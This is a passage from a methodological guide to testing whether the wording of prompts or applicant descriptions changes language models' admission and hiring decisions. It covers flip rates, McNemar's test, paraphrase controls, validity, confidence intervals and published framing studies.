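In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) measured how much models' answers vary when the wording stays the same. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, chose the better of two chatbot answers to each of 29 tasks, 50 times per task. On average, 13.6% of runs went against the majority for that task. The runs were unanimous on about three tasks in ten, but on more than a quarter of tasks, over 20% of runs went against the majority. Setting the temperature to zero reduced the disagreement but did not eliminate it. The paired answers were deliberately close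 in quality, and their order varied at random, so the order may have caused some of the disagreement.

In Yagubyan's data, a majority vote needed 11 runs on average to have a 95% chance of matching the majority of all 50 runs, and 15 for the least stable tasks. Decisions about applicants may need more or fewer runs. A pilot with 20 or 30 borderline applicants would give a better estimate.

Yagubyan's 13.6% is the share of runs that differ from the majority decision. The repeat-run baseline, which is how often the decision changes when the same prompt is run again, is higher. If there are only two possible answers and a share *m* of runs differs from the majority, two runs picked at random disagree with probability 2*m*(1 − *m*), which is about 24% for *m* = 13.6%. A tester who used 13.6% as the baseline for flips between two single runs would set it far too low.

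### Admission rate difference and flip rate

Two measures summarise the coded answers. Let *a*ᵢ⁺ be 1 if the model admits applicant *i* under positive wording and 0 if it rejects them, and let *a*ᵢ⁻ be the same under negative wording. For *N* applicants:

Admission rate difference = (1/N) Σ (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻)

Flip rate = (1/N) × the number of applicants for whom aᵢ⁺ ≠ aᵢ⁻

The admission rate difference measures whether one wording helps applicants on average. The flip rate counts every changed decision, in either direction. If the tester runs each version several times, they can calculate the admission rate difference from the share of runs that admit the applicant, and the flip rate from the majority decision.

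Suppose a model judges 200 applicants under both wordings:

| | Admitted under negative wording | Rejected under negative wording | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted under positive wording | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| Rejected under positive wording | 10 | 100 | 110 |
| Total | 70 | 130 | 200 |

The model admits 90 of the 200 applicants (45%) under positive wording and 70 (35%) under negative wording, so the admission rate difference is 10 percentage points. It admits 30 applicants only under positive wording and 10 only under negative wording. The decision therefore changes for 40 applicants, and the flip rate is 20%.

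McNemar's test checks whether the changed decisions lean in one direction. It ignores the 160 applicants whose decision stayed the same. If neither wording had an advantage, the other 40 should split about evenly, and the statistic measures how far they depart from that:

(30 − 10)² / (30 + 10) = 400 / 40 = 10

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time and a value of 10 or more about 0.2% of the time. The positive wording very probably helped.

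The test gets its statistical power from comparing decisions about the same applicant. If the tester treated the 45% and the 35% as results from two unrelated groups of 200 people, the corresponding statistic would be only about 4.2, because differences between applicants would add noise.

Failing to match applicants can also produce a false effect. Vohra and Ravikiran studied whether names that suggest an applicant's race change a model's ratings, and whether rewording the instructions makes a difference. Under one reworded instruction, applications with Black names averaged 3.01 on a five-point scale, while those with White names averaged 3.43. But the schedule for that part of the experiment happened to pair Black names with weaker applications. When the researchers compared names on the same applications, the effect of the rewording nearly disappeared.

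If the 30 and the 10 in the table were both 20, each wording would admit 80 applicants, and the admission rate difference and McNemar's statistic would both be zero. The flip rate would still be 20%, meaning that one applicant in five would get a different decision. Reporting only the admission rate difference would make the model look unaffected by the wording.

Those 40 flips may have occurred because the wording helps some applicants and hurts others, or because the model is inconsistent whatever the wording. The repeat-run baseline helps to separate these explanations. If identical prompts give different decisions for 12% of applicants, the 20% flip rate is 8 percentage points above the baseline.

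It takes a little algebra to see what those 8 points mean. Suppose the model admits an applicant with probability *p*⁺ under positive wording and *p*⁻ under negative wording. One run of each version gives different decisions with probability

p⁺(1 − p⁻) + p⁻(1 − p⁺)

Two runs of the positive version disagree with probability 2*p*⁺(1 − *p*⁺), and two runs of the negative version with probability 2*p*⁻(1 − *p*⁻). Subtracting the average of these two baselines leaves

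(p⁺ − p⁻)²

The excess is therefore the squared change in an applicant's chance of admission, averaged over all applicants. An excess of 8 points could mean that 8% of applicants went from certain admission to certain rejection or the reverse, while nothing changed for anyone else. It could also mean that everyone's chance moved by about 28 percentage points, since 0.28² is about 0.08. We could distinguish these cases with more runs per applicant.

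The baseline has to be calculated the same way as the flip rate. If the tester compares majority votes over ten runs, the baseline should compare two such votes on the same prompt. Majority votes vary less than single answers, so a single-run baseline would hide a real effect.

### Smaller shifts and changes in rank

A favourable phrase may raise an applicant's chance of admission from 60% to 95% without changing the majority decision. To catch such shifts, testers compare the whole distribution of answers. The L1 distance adds up the changes in the share of each possible answer *y*:

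L1 = Σ |p⁺(y) − p⁻(y)|

With only two possible answers, this distance is twice the change in the admission rate. For the applicant who goes from 60% to 95%, the distance is 0.35 + 0.35 = 0.70. An applicant who drops from 55% to 45% has a distance of only 0.20, although the majority decision flips. Hwang and colleagues report flips with large and small distances separately, which distinguishes firm reversals from flips in borderline cases.

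Some researchers halve the L1 distance so that it runs from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 2. Hwang and colleagues print both versions. They call 0.3 the boundary of a large shift and describe it as a change of 30 percentage points, which is true only of the halved version. But the standard deviations of their distances reach 0.72, and a quantity that lies between 0 and 1 cannot have a standard deviation much above 0.5. Their distances must therefore be on the 0-to-2 scale, where 0.3 is a change of 15 percentage points. A tester who reports L1 should state which version they used.

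For rankings, the usual measure is Kendall's tau. It looks at every pair of applicants and asks whether the two are in the same order in both rankings. If *C* pairs keep their order, *R* pairs reverse it, and there are *n* applicants with no ties:

τ = (C − R) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Identical rankings have a tau of 1, and fully reversed rankings have a tau of −1. Six applicants form 15 pairs, so if 2 pairs reverse, tau is (13 − 2)/15, or 0.73. Chen and Xiao calculated tau separately for the six applicants in each occupation and averaged the results, since it makes no sense to rank nurses against programmers.

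Tau can miss the framing effect that matters most to an applicant. If favourable wording adds two points to everybody's score, the ranking stays the same and tau is 1. In reality, only some files will have flattering prose, so those two points could change an applicant's rank. A more realistic test is to reword one applicant's file at a time, leave the others unchanged, and record how many places that applicant moves.

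### What a paraphrase control adds

The repeat-run baseline accounts for randomness, while the paraphrase control also captures a model's reaction to any change of words.

FRAGILE, a benchmark that Hwang and colleagues published in May 2026, shows how much this control can change a conclusion, although none of its scenarios are about applicants. The researchers tested three small open models from 2024 and took the majority of ten sampled answers to each prompt. The table gives the percentage of decisions that changed under each kind of slanted wording, with the percentage that changed under a neutral paraphrase in brackets.

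| Kind of wording | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B v0.3 | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stresses a value such as security | 39.9 (18.0) | 36.3 (21.4) | 47.2 (21.5) |
| Makes consequences feel near or distant | 30.2 (23.3) | 23.0 (15.9) | 37.9 (19.8) |
| Uses more vivid language | 17.4 (18.5) | 8.6 (11.3) | 14.0 (14.0) |

Value-laden wording changed 36 to 47% of decisions, and the control paraphrases changed 18 to 22%. Roughly half of the changes could therefore have happened under any rewording, but a substantial effect remains. Vivid language had no effect beyond that of paraphrasing. It reversed 17% of Llama's decisions, but a plain paraphrase reversed slightly more. Without the control, a tester might have attributed those reversals to the vivid language.

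Value-laden wording also produced about twice as many flips with a large shift in the answers as paraphrase did. In Mistral, 34.8% of decisions flipped this way under value-laden wording and 17.1% under paraphrase. In Qwen, the figures were 36.4% and 17.8%.

The comparison is somewhat biased towards finding an effect, because the slanted versions always pushed against the model's original choice, while the paraphrases pushed in no particular direction. If the slant had supported the original choice half the time, fewer decisions would have changed. The FRAGILE figures are therefore better evidence of how easily wording can change a decision than of how often it would do so in ordinary files.

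An admissions test should compare the paraphrase and both slanted versions, positive and negative, with the same neutral version. Comparing the positive version directly with the negative one would combine two departures from neutral, while the paraphrase makes only one, so the raw flip rates would not be comparable. The paraphrase should also change about as much text as the slanted versions do. If it swaps one word while they rewrite the personal statement, they could flip more decisions simply because they change more text.

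### Why a stable system can still be wrong

A program that rejects everyone has a flip rate of zero, however qualified the applicants are. New wording may also change a wrong decision to the right one. Testers therefore need to measure validity too, which is how often the model prefers the applicant they designed to be stronger.

Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, set out what "stronger" can safely mean. One candidate is stronger than another if they have every job-relevant qualification the other has and at least one more. Under this rule nobody has to decide whether a master's degree outweighs three years of experience. With *s* for the model's score and *M* for the number of such pairs:

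Validity = (1/M) × the number of pairs in which s(stronger) > s(weaker)

Chen and Xiao use this formula, which counts equal scores as failures. A model that scores from 1 to 5 will produce many ties, so it may look less valid than one that scores from 0 to 100. Castleman and colleagues allow the model to abstain and separate two errors: choosing the weaker candidate, and abstaining when one candidate is clearly stronger. When two candidates are equally qualified, abstaining is correct. If the model has to choose between them, each should win about half the time.

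Chen and Xiao's results show that stable decisions can still be inaccurate. BM25, a traditional keyword-matching program, changed only 4% of its decisions between candidates when the CVs' presentation changed, but it preferred the stronger candidate in only 49% of pairs. It was stable partly because the altered CVs kept many of the phrases it searches for. The most accurate language model preferred the stronger candidate in 78% of pairs, but its decisions changed far more often.

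Specialists may dispute the "known" order of two candidates. Roy and colleagues asked 15 specialists to compare their edited CVs with the originals, and about 80% of the judgements agreed with the intended order. Some of the choices marked as a model's errors may therefore be ones a specialist would agree with.

Validity is most useful in a framing test when the tester calculates it separately for each wording. A drop under negative wording would mean that the wording makes the model's decisions less accurate as well as less favourable. In a harder version of the test, the tester describes the stronger applicant unfavourably and the weaker one favourably, then counts how often the model rates the weaker applicant higher.

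### Confidence intervals

Another 200 applicants would not have given exactly the same results. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty, and the bootstrap is a simple way to obtain one:

1. Draw 200 applicants at random from the original 200, putting each back after drawing it, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all of an applicant's answers together, under both wordings and from every run.
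3. Calculate the admission rate difference and the other measures for this new set.
4. Repeat 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

In the original example, the interval for the 10-point difference runs from about 4 to 16 points. The 8-point excess over the baseline is less certain. If the 12% came from 200 pairs of runs, the interval for the excess runs from roughly 1 to 15 points.

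Step 2 is easy to get wrong. Ten runs for each of 200 applicants give 2,000 answers per wording, but there are still only 200 applicants. Drawing from the 2,000 answers as if they were independent would make the interval far too narrow.

The same applies to applicants who share a template or an occupation. Chen and Xiao's 102 candidates yielded 1,250 comparisons, with each candidate appearing in several. The researchers therefore resampled whole occupations as well as individual comparisons, drawing 17 occupations with replacement from the original 17. Resampling by occupation gave an interval of 37% to 60% for the keyword program's validity, so the program might have been somewhat better or worse than a coin toss. They treat these intervals as exploratory because 17 occupations are too few for much precision. Similarly, if 200 applicants come from ten templates, the tester should resample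 the templates.

A large number of requests can obscure how few distinct applicants a study tested. Vohra and Ravikiran made 40,726 requests, but all their hiring applications came from 12 basic profiles. They left out each profile in turn to check that no single one drove the results. That is a good precaution, but it can't show how a model would treat a kind of applicant missing from all 12.

### When the test finds no effect

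If the difference between two wordings is not statistically significant, the wording may have no effect, or the test may have been too small to detect one. To tell these apart, the tester has to decide before collecting data on the smallest effect that would matter, called the margin. The margin should be based on the consequences of a difference that size. With 1,200 applicants, for example, a difference of 5 percentage points in the admission rate means 60 more or fewer admissions.

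An equivalence test then checks whether the data rule out effects as large as the margin in either direction. To pass, the entire 90% confidence interval must lie between minus the margin and plus the margin. In the example with 20 flips each way, the difference is zero, but the interval runs from about −5.2 to +5.2 points, so a test with a 5-point margin narrowly fails to show that the wordings are equivalent. With 400 applicants and the same proportions, the interval would shrink to about ±3.7 points and the test would show equivalence.

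Even that success would show only that neither wording helps applicants more than the other on average, because the flip rate would still be 20%. To call individual decisions stable, the tester also needs to set a margin for how far the flip rate can exceed the repeat-run baseline.

Vohra and Ravikiran applied this method to racial and gender bias. They based their margins on effects reported in an earlier study, including 0.067 of a rank for the rankings. Their first hiring experiment found no significant difference in rank between Black and White names, but its 95% interval ran from −0.15 to +0.20, which did not exclude a penalty of 0.067. After they added 12,000 ranked places, the interval narrowed to between −0.044 and +0.060, and the equivalence test ruled out a penalty that large. They decided on the extension after seeing the first result, which makes the evidence a little weaker than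 if they had planned it. The experiments on loan applications and medical triage were too small to detect an effect of 0.067, so their nonsignificant results don't show whether there was one.

Significance and equivalence tests can seem to conflict. In the hiring ratings, Black names had an advantage of 0.047 points, with a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.092. Taken alone, this advantage is just distinguishable from zero, but it is also reliably smaller than the researchers' margin of 0.090. The effect may be real but too small to matter by their standard. It was no longer significant after they corrected for making 36 comparisons. Framing tests need the same kind of correction, because someone who tries 20 pairs of phrases at the usual 5% level should expect about one false alarm.

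A tester can also check the method by planting an effect of known size. Vohra and Ravikiran inserted artificial disparities into their triage rankings and ran the usual analysis. It estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19, but it could not reliably distinguish disparities of 0.10 or less from zero. In a framing test, the tester could change the recorded decisions for, say, 5% of applicants under one wording and see whether the analysis finds the difference.

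## Asking whether to admit or whether to reject

An institution can ask a model whether to admit an applicant or whether to reject them, and a consistent model admits the same people either way.

### Choosing and rejecting in people

In 1993 the psychologist Eldar Shafir gave people eight decision problems, asking some to choose an option and others to reject one. Each problem had an "enriched" option, with greater strengths and greater weaknesses than the alternative. An admissions equivalent would be an applicant with a prize-winning thesis and two failed courses, compared with one who had average marks throughout. On average, the percentage of people who chose the enriched option and the percentage who rejected it added up to more than 100, the total expected if the wording made no difference. Shafir argued that people give more weight to strengths when choosing and to weaknesses when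 rejecting.

Later researchers had trouble repeating this. Many Labs 2, a large 2018 project, found a small effect in the opposite direction, according to FORRT's record of replication attempts, *Choosing versus rejecting*. Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021), in *Accentuation and compatibility*, repeated all eight problems with 1,026 people. Two problems showed effects like the originals, two showed opposite effects and four showed none. Shafir and Cheek (2024), in *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later*, replied that some features that counted as strengths or weaknesses in 1993 no longer did. When they updated the features, they found the original pattern again.

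Shafir's explanation predicts that a single applicant is more likely to be admitted when the question is whether to admit than when it is whether to reject. Given that replication record, the prediction is shaky even for people, and the largest reported effect in a language model's admissions decisions is in the opposite direction.

### BiasBuster

Echterhoff, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Bias in Decision-Making with LLMs*, ran the first direct test on admissions. Each of their BiasBuster prompts casts the model as an admissions officer for a computer science programme at a large American university, with an acceptance rate of about 30%. It then gives a synthetic profile with the student's degree, university, grade average, test scores, research interest and a mark out of ten for reference letters. The prompt ends with "Will you admit this student?" or "Will you reject this student?"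 The dataset has 1,000 base prompts, each in an admit, a reject and a neutral form.

The table gives the admission rates before the researchers tried any remedies. All four models date from 2023.

| Model | Admitted when asked whether to admit | Admitted when asked whether to reject | Admission rate difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 37.5% | 78.0% | −40.5 points |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 68.5% | 52.0% | +16.5 points |
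| Llama 2 13B | 0.2% | 6.2% | −6.0 points |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.2% | 0.0% | +0.2 points |

GPT-4 admitted more than twice as many students when asked whether to reject them as when asked whether to admit them. GPT-3.5-turbo's decisions shifted by less, in the direction Shafir's explanation predicts.

The two models moved in opposite directions, so comparing them on only one question would be misleading. GPT-4 looks much stricter than GPT-3.5-turbo when asked whether to admit, but much more lenient when asked whether to reject. Averaged over both questions, GPT-4 admitted 58% of applicants and GPT-3.5-turbo admitted 60%, both nearly twice the stated 30%.

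To save money, the researchers limited the GPT models to 400 prompts per experiment. Every admission rate they report for these models is a multiple of half a percentage point, which suggests that they used 200 students for each question. If so, GPT-4 admitted 75 of 200 students under one question and 156 of 200 under the other.

The paper doesn't report how many individual decisions changed, but the admission rates limit the possible range. If each model saw the same students under both questions, the flip rate was between 40.5% and 84.5% for GPT-4 and between 16.5% and 79.5% for GPT-3.5-turbo. Even at the top of these ranges, McNemar's test statistic is about 39 for GPT-4 and 7 for GPT-3.5-turbo, both above the 3.84 threshold for significance at the 5% level.

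Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the experiment had no baseline from repeated runs of the same prompt, so it is unclear how many of the flips came from ordinary inconsistency. It also used only one phrasing of each question, and "Will you turn this student down?" might have given a different result from "Will you reject this student?" The published rates omit the neutral form, which would have helped to show whether the admit question made GPT-4 stricter or the reject question made it more lenient.

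The Llama 2 results provide little evidence about framing, because these models rejected almost everyone. The 7B model admitted two students in 1,000 under one question and none under the other.

The 13B model's result is harder to interpret. Its admission rate rose by 6 percentage points, much less than GPT-4's, but its odds of admitting a student rose 33-fold, from 2 admissions per 998 rejections to 62 per 938, while GPT-4's rose about sixfold. The 33-fold figure depends on two admitted students, so one more or one fewer would change it greatly. Testers need stronger applicants or a different prompt to measure how wording affects a model that admits so few people.

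### Whether GPT-4 was inclined to answer "no"

GPT-4 may lean towards "no". If the models had replied with yes or no, GPT-4's admission rates would correspond to answering "no" to 62.5% of the admit questions and 78.0% of the reject questions. A preference for "no" lowers admissions when the question is whether to admit and raises them when it is whether to reject, which matches the pattern in the table. GPT-3.5-turbo would have answered "yes" to 68.5% of the admit questions and 48.0% of the reject questions, a slight lean towards "yes".

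However, the full prompt in the paper's appendix includes an instruction to answer with one word, "admit" or "reject". If GPT-4 followed that instruction, it never answered "no", so a tendency to say "no" can't explain its decisions. The paper does not describe how the researchers classified other replies, and misclassifying a bare "no" could create or hide a difference between the two wordings.

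The models might also have ignored the verb and answered both questions as if they were about whether to admit. If GPT-4 did this and replied with yes or no, it would answer "yes" for 37.5% of students under either question. A tester would then count the "no" replies to the reject question as admissions, so GPT-4's apparent admission rate would rise to 62.5%. GPT-3.5-turbo's would fall from 68.5% to 31.5% for the same reason.

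This account is attractive because the same mistake would move the two models in opposite directions, since GPT-4 admitted fewer than half the students under the admit question and GPT-3.5-turbo admitted more than half. But it can't fully explain GPT-4's result. Overlooking the verb every time would produce an admission rate of only 62.5% under the reject question, and GPT-4 admitted 78.0%. The account also depends on yes/no replies. If a model answers "admit" or "reject" and overlooks the verb in the question, it will make the same decision both times, so the tester will see no framing effect.

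If GPT-4 did answer as instructed, the remaining explanations are that it tends to disagree with whatever the question proposes, that it avoids repeating the question's verb, or that it took the question as a hint, as people do. Someone who asks "Will you reject this student?" may sound as if they doubt that rejection is right. The published results don't distinguish between these explanations.

### Smaller differences in models from 2024

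In February 2025, Jiangen He and Jiqun Liu published another test on the BiasBuster students, in *Investigating the Impact of LLM Personality on Cognitive Bias Manifestation*. They used four models from 2024, set the temperature to zero and allowed only the replies "reject" and "admit".

| Model | Admitted when asked whether to admit | Admitted when asked whether to reject | Admission rate difference |
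|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.8% | 50.1% | −6.3 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.1% | 5.4% | −1.3 points |
| Llama 3 70B | 24.5% | 29.7% | −5.2 points |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.2% | 0.0% | +2.2 points |

Three of the four models admitted slightly more students when asked whether to reject them, as GPT-4 had. The two smallest differences come from models that rejected about 95% or more of students, so they are no better evidence of stability than the Llama 2 results.

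GPT-4o's difference is less than a sixth of GPT-4's, so evidently not every capable model shows a 40-point effect on these profiles. But He and Liu also put the profiles in a different prompt, placed "reject" before "admit" in the answer instruction, and probably tested more students, so the comparison doesn't prove that OpenAI fixed the problem after GPT-4. Running both models on the same prompts with the same settings would show how much of the difference comes from the model.

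He and Liu didn't report a flip rate. GPT-4o's admission rates are consistent with a flip rate anywhere from 6.3% to 93.9%, though the true rate is probably far below the upper limit.

They ran the experiment mainly to see what happens when the prompt gives the model a personality, such as extraverted or conscientious. With any of the five traits they tried, the difference between the two questions shrank to less than one percentage point for GPT-4o. The paper counts this as a reduction in bias. But the same prompts cut GPT-4o's admission rate from between 44% and 50% to between 1% and 4%, so there were almost no admissions left for the question to affect. Llama 3 70B still admitted 13% to 51% of students, depending on the trait and the question, and every trait increased its difference, from 5.2 points to between 8 and 18. Before anyone adopts a prompt that seems to remove a framing effect,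 it is worth checking how the prompt changes the admission rate.

### Negated questions in other tasks

Few researchers have asked models whether to reject an applicant instead of whether to admit one. *DeFrame* includes reversed decision questions in its 70Decisions-Framed benchmark, but uses them to compare groups of people. There are more studies of other judgements, and they cover newer models.

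In *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models as judges on four high-stakes evaluation tasks, putting each question in a positive and a negative form. The judgements differed significantly between the two forms. Some model families tended to agree with the question and others to reject it. The admissions results were similarly mixed, although GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo moved in opposite directions despite coming from the same developer, so a tester shouldn't assume that a new model will behave like its predecessor.

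Mistakes with the word "not" are another possible cause. In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) gave 16 models 14 moral dilemmas, such as whether a repairman should rob a store to pay for his daughter's surgery. Each model had to agree or disagree with a proposal worded as "He should rob the store" or "He should not rob the store". The researchers counted disagreement with the negative version as endorsement of the action.

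By this count, four small open models endorsed the action 24% of the time under "should" and 77% under "should not". The rate rose from 25% to 34% for eight American commercial models and fell from 37% to 21% for four Chinese models. In *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026), a companion audit of 23 models, Elkins and Chun told the models to think through the ethics before deciding. The rate for the small open models still rose from 29% to 80%.

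The researchers calculate a signed measure of inconsistency by adding the share of agreement with "should" to the share of agreement with "should not" and subtracting one. For admissions, the same calculation with agreement to admit and agreement to reject gives exactly the admission rate difference. The small open models scored −0.54 and the Chinese models +0.16. In BiasBuster, GPT-4's result was −0.405, close to the small open models' score, and GPT-3.5-turbo's was +0.165, nearly the same as the Chinese models' score.

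Elkins and Chun interpret a large negative score as a sign that the model ignores "not". The small models' results fit this interpretation, since they agreed with roughly a quarter of the proposals whether or not the word was there. But a general tendency to disagree would produce the same numbers.

The audit also shows how much the results depend on the coding of answers. Two trained annotators read 198 responses, including the models' reasoning. The automatic count had treated 102 of these as endorsements, but the annotators found that 39 of them were not, and in 25 of those 39 the reasoning opposed the action. For example, a model might "disagree" with "He should not rob the store" while explaining that robbery is wrong. By the annotators' labels, support for the action fell slightly, from 34% under "should" to 26% under "should not", whereas the automatic count had shown a steep rise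 for the small models. The sample is small, but it suggests that many apparent reversals were muddled answers rather than changed moral judgements.

The difference between a muddled answer and a changed judgement matters less to an applicant than to a researcher. If software reads only the model's one-word answer, either one loses the applicant a place.

These findings apply most directly to prompts that contain "not", such as "Should we not admit this applicant?", and less to "Will you reject this student?", which has no "not" for a model to miss. Moral dilemmas also allow a middle position, since someone who disagrees with a ban on an action may think the action is permissible but not required. In admissions, "no, I would not reject this student" could mean putting the student on a waiting list or offering an interview. BiasBuster ruled out that reading by allowing only "admit" and "reject",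 and a yes/no test would have to state that these are the only outcomes.

### Yes/no tendencies

There is good evidence that some models favour one answer word. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested models for the human tendency to agree with survey questions and found that they leaned towards "no" instead, whether "no" meant agreement or disagreement. When Braun changed neutral English questions with options A and B into yes/no questions, the number of answers equivalent to B rose by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. The models were already a generation old at the time.

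*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tests ten newer models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families on moral dilemmas. It shows why reversing a question can't by itself reveal what causes a difference in answers. A model that answers "yes" is agreeing with the proposal, using a particular word, and picking the option that the prompt usually prints first, and any of these could make it favor that answer.

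Huang separated them by varying one at a time:

1. Ask whether the model approves of a course of action, then whether it opposes it.
2. Print "yes" first in half the prompts and "no" first in the other half, which reveals any preference for a position.
3. Replace "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, and switch which label means which answer. Any remaining preference for agreeing or disagreeing can't come from the words.

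The results differed sharply between models. With extended reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 endorsed a course of action 91 percentage points less often when that meant answering "yes" than when it meant answering "no". About 70 points of this gap came from the word and 21 from its position. With neutral labels, the model showed no clear preference for agreeing or disagreeing.

GPT-5.6-Luna, without reasoning, had nearly the opposite profile. Reversing the yes/no question changed its answers by only 8 points, too little to distinguish from zero. But with neutral labels, it favoured the affirmative verdict by 42 points. Presumably a bias against the word "yes" had cancelled out a bias towards agreeing. A tester who only reversed the yes/no question would have judged the model consistent.

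More reasoning made some models less sensitive to wording, but not others. Sonnet 4.5's gap shrank by 70 points when it reasoned at length, while Luna's stayed the same at every reasoning setting, even though its preference for the affirmative verdict fell from 42 points to 22. Elkins and Chun also found that a reasoning version of Grok 4.1 was less than half as sensitive to their four wordings as the version without reasoning. Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce sensitivity.

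In Huang's data, there was almost no bias on dilemmas where a model strongly favored one answer. The bias appeared where the model was close to evenly split. The same probably holds for applicants, so the size of a framing effect would depend on how many applicants in the pool are borderline.

### Finding the cause in an admissions test

BiasBuster's answer format rules out some of Huang's causes. "Admit" and "reject" mean the same thing under both questions and appear in the same order, so a preference for either word or position would affect both admission rates and wouldn't by itself favour one question. The model could still prefer agreeing or disagreeing with the question. The largest such preferences Huang found were for agreeing, which would raise admissions under the admit question, as in GPT-3.5-turbo. GPT-4's results would require a preference for disagreeing.

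Changing the answer format can narrow things down further. The table shows how each cause would affect admissions if it acted alone.

| Cause | Yes/no answers | "Admit"/"reject" answers | A/B answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model prefers the word "no" | more admissions under the reject question | no difference | no difference |
| Model overlooks the verb in the question | more under the reject question if it admits fewer than half, fewer if it admits more than half | no difference | no difference |
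| Model tends to disagree with the proposal | more under the reject question | more under the reject question | more under the reject question |
| Model avoids repeating the question's verb | no difference | more under the reject question | little or no difference |

The A/B column assumes that the prompt states which letter means admit and that the tester swaps the letters in half the runs. Each applicant needs eight prompts to cover two questions, two assignments of the letters and two orders of the options. Adding a few phrasings of each question, such as "offer a place" and "turn down", would help show whether a single verb is responsible for any difference in decisions.

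The tester can also compare the answers to both questions with a free-text answer. Huang described each dilemma and its two possible courses of action, let the models state a decision in their own words, and had a separate model record each decision. Two recording models from different families agreed on 99.3% of the answers. For an applicant, the tester could ask the model what it would do with the application. If the free-text decision matches the answer to the admit question but not the answer to the reject question, the reject question is probably distorting the decisions.

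The wording of the question can also matter indirectly when a system reviews many applicants in one conversation. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, had 12 models judge code, online comments and meals after a series of yes/no verdicts. A history of mostly "no" or mostly "yes" shifted the next answer in the same direction by about five percentage points on average, and the effect of "no" was about one and a half times as large. If a programme admits 30% of applicants, asking whether to admit produces mostly "no" answers, and asking whether to reject produces mostly "yes" answers. Both histories should make the model more likely to reject the next applicant, but the effect should be larger when the question is whether to admit. An admissions office can avoid this by starting a new conversation for each applicant.

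## Changing how the applicant is described

Experiments that change only the description of the applicant have produced very different results. When Chen and Xiao rewrote CVs without altering the facts, up to 46% of a model's comparisons between candidates changed. In another experiment from 2026, adding distressing personal stories to loan applications, grade appeals and medical cases changed approval rates by about a tenth of a percentage point.

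### The same qualifications in a rewritten CV

Chen and Xiao used 102 fictional candidates across 17 occupations. Each had an original bullet-point CV and four altered versions with the same facts: one padded, one turned into paragraphs, one polished in tone, and one garbled as if by text-extraction software.

After a model had scored each CV separately, the researchers compared two candidates for the same job, first using the original CVs and then with both CVs altered in the same way. They ran 1,000 of these before-and-after comparisons for each system. In the table, BM25 and TF-IDF are keyword-matching programs, and the rest are language models.

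| System | Validity | Flip rate | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.1% | 29.6% | 0.755 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 64.4% | 41.4% | 0.630 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 61.1% | 31.1% | 0.732 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 57.6% | 45.6% | 0.590 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 55.5% | 37.7% | 0.682 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 55.1% | 28.5% | 0.762 |
| BM25 | 48.8% | 4.0% | 0.992 |
| TF-IDF | 47.6% | 5.2% | 0.979 |

The figures for the two Llama models and Gemma come from prompts in the chat format their developers used in training. With plain-text prompts, Llama 3.1's validity was only 62.2% and its flip rate was 35.7%. The chat format raised Gemma's validity from 28.7% to 57.6%, but it also raised the flip rate from 36.3% to 45.6%. A badly formatted prompt can therefore make a model look less accurate than it is, but correcting the format doesn't make its decisions stable.

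Some of the flips would matter little to an applicant. The six candidates for each occupation form 15 pairs, and in three of them both candidates are in the same tier of qualification. If their scores are equal at first, any small change puts one ahead and counts as a flip. Chen and Xiao also did not report how often flips occur when the same prompt is run again, and they did not test a neutral paraphrase, so the flip rates may include some ordinary inconsistency.

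In another respect, the flip rates may understate the problem. Both CVs in each comparison had the same alteration, so an alteration that raised every score equally would cause no flips. The published results don't show which alterations raise scores and which lower them.

Chen and Xiao break down the flips by type of alteration for only one model, Qwen 2.5 7B:

- Garbled text extraction changed 47.2% of comparisons.
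- Polished prose changed 40.4%.
- Paragraphs instead of bullets changed 38.0%.
- Padding changed 25.2%.

The largest effect has little to do with how an applicant writes. An applicant whose two-column template confuses the software might be worse off than one who writes clumsy sentences. But Qwen chose the stronger candidate in only 55.5% of pairs, not reliably more often than the keyword programs did. Chen and Xiao treat its breakdown as an illustration.

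The keyword programs look much more stable than the language models, but the test favoured them. They count words from the job's requirements, and the altered CVs kept many of those words. If a rewrite had changed "bookkeeping" to "kept the accounts", a keyword program could have missed the skill, while a language model would probably have recognised it.

Chen and Xiao also wrote a program that looked for the exact phrases and the years of experience. It ranked every pair correctly, and its decisions never changed. The way they built the CVs guaranteed this result, but the result still confirms that every version contained enough information to rank the candidates.

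All six language models are small open models from 2024 with at most 8 billion parameters. A larger or newer model might be much less sensitive to presentation.

### Recognising equal and better candidates

Castleman and colleagues tested larger models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. They took 186 job advertisements from the recruitment platform Greenhouse and had Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro write CVs for each job. A base CV had exactly the required qualifications, and other versions added or removed one to three. Each tested model saw two CVs and could choose one or abstain.

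To create equally qualified pairs, the researchers reworded a copy of a CV without changing its qualifications. They then gave the two versions names, awards or memberships that suggested applicants of different races or genders. The correct response was to abstain.

In the table, a range shows the results for CVs by the two different writers. The last column covers software engineering jobs only.

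| Model | Chose the better CV, one qualification apart | Chose the better CV, three apart | Abstained on equal CVs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 98% | 99% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74–82% | 96–99% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73–84% | 95–99% | 75% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 66–73% | 91–95% | 90% |
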